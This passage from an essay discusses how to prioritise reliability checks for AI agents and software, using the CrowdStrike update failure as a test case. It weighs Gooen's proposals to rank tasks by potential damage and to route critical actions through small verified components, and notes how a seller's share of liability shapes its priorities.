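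The CrowdStrike failure is a hard case for such a filter. A configuration update caused it, and Delta alleges that CrowdStrike sent the update out without even minimal testing and without releasing it in stages. A filter that ranked actions by how routine they looked would probably have passed this one, while a filter that ranked them by how many computers they could affect would have flagged it.

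A commenter on Gooen's post asked how the "top" tasks were ranked. The reply gave the example of an agent working on a production database, especially one for nuclear weapons. That suggests ranking tasks by the damage a mistake could do, which is often easier to judge than the chance of a mistake. Gooen concedes that the approach fails if risk is spread widely across tasks.

Gooen also proposes routing a process's critical work through a small part of it, as a company does when it lets only a few employees use its bank account. This approach needs no filter. A shop can let its chatbot discuss anything but have a small verified program issue every refund, and the grid operator can let only the checker release a plan. The file parser is already a small part of a larger product, and a proof about it covers every file it reads, including those that look routine.

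If the market decides, companies will spend most where their own losses are highest. Gooen expects that if someone sold a more reliable agent at 100 times the price, customers would use it by default for some of their most important cases. But a seller that bears 3.4% of a $44 million loss would lose only $1.5 million, so it will give that task lower priority than one that could cost it $2 million.
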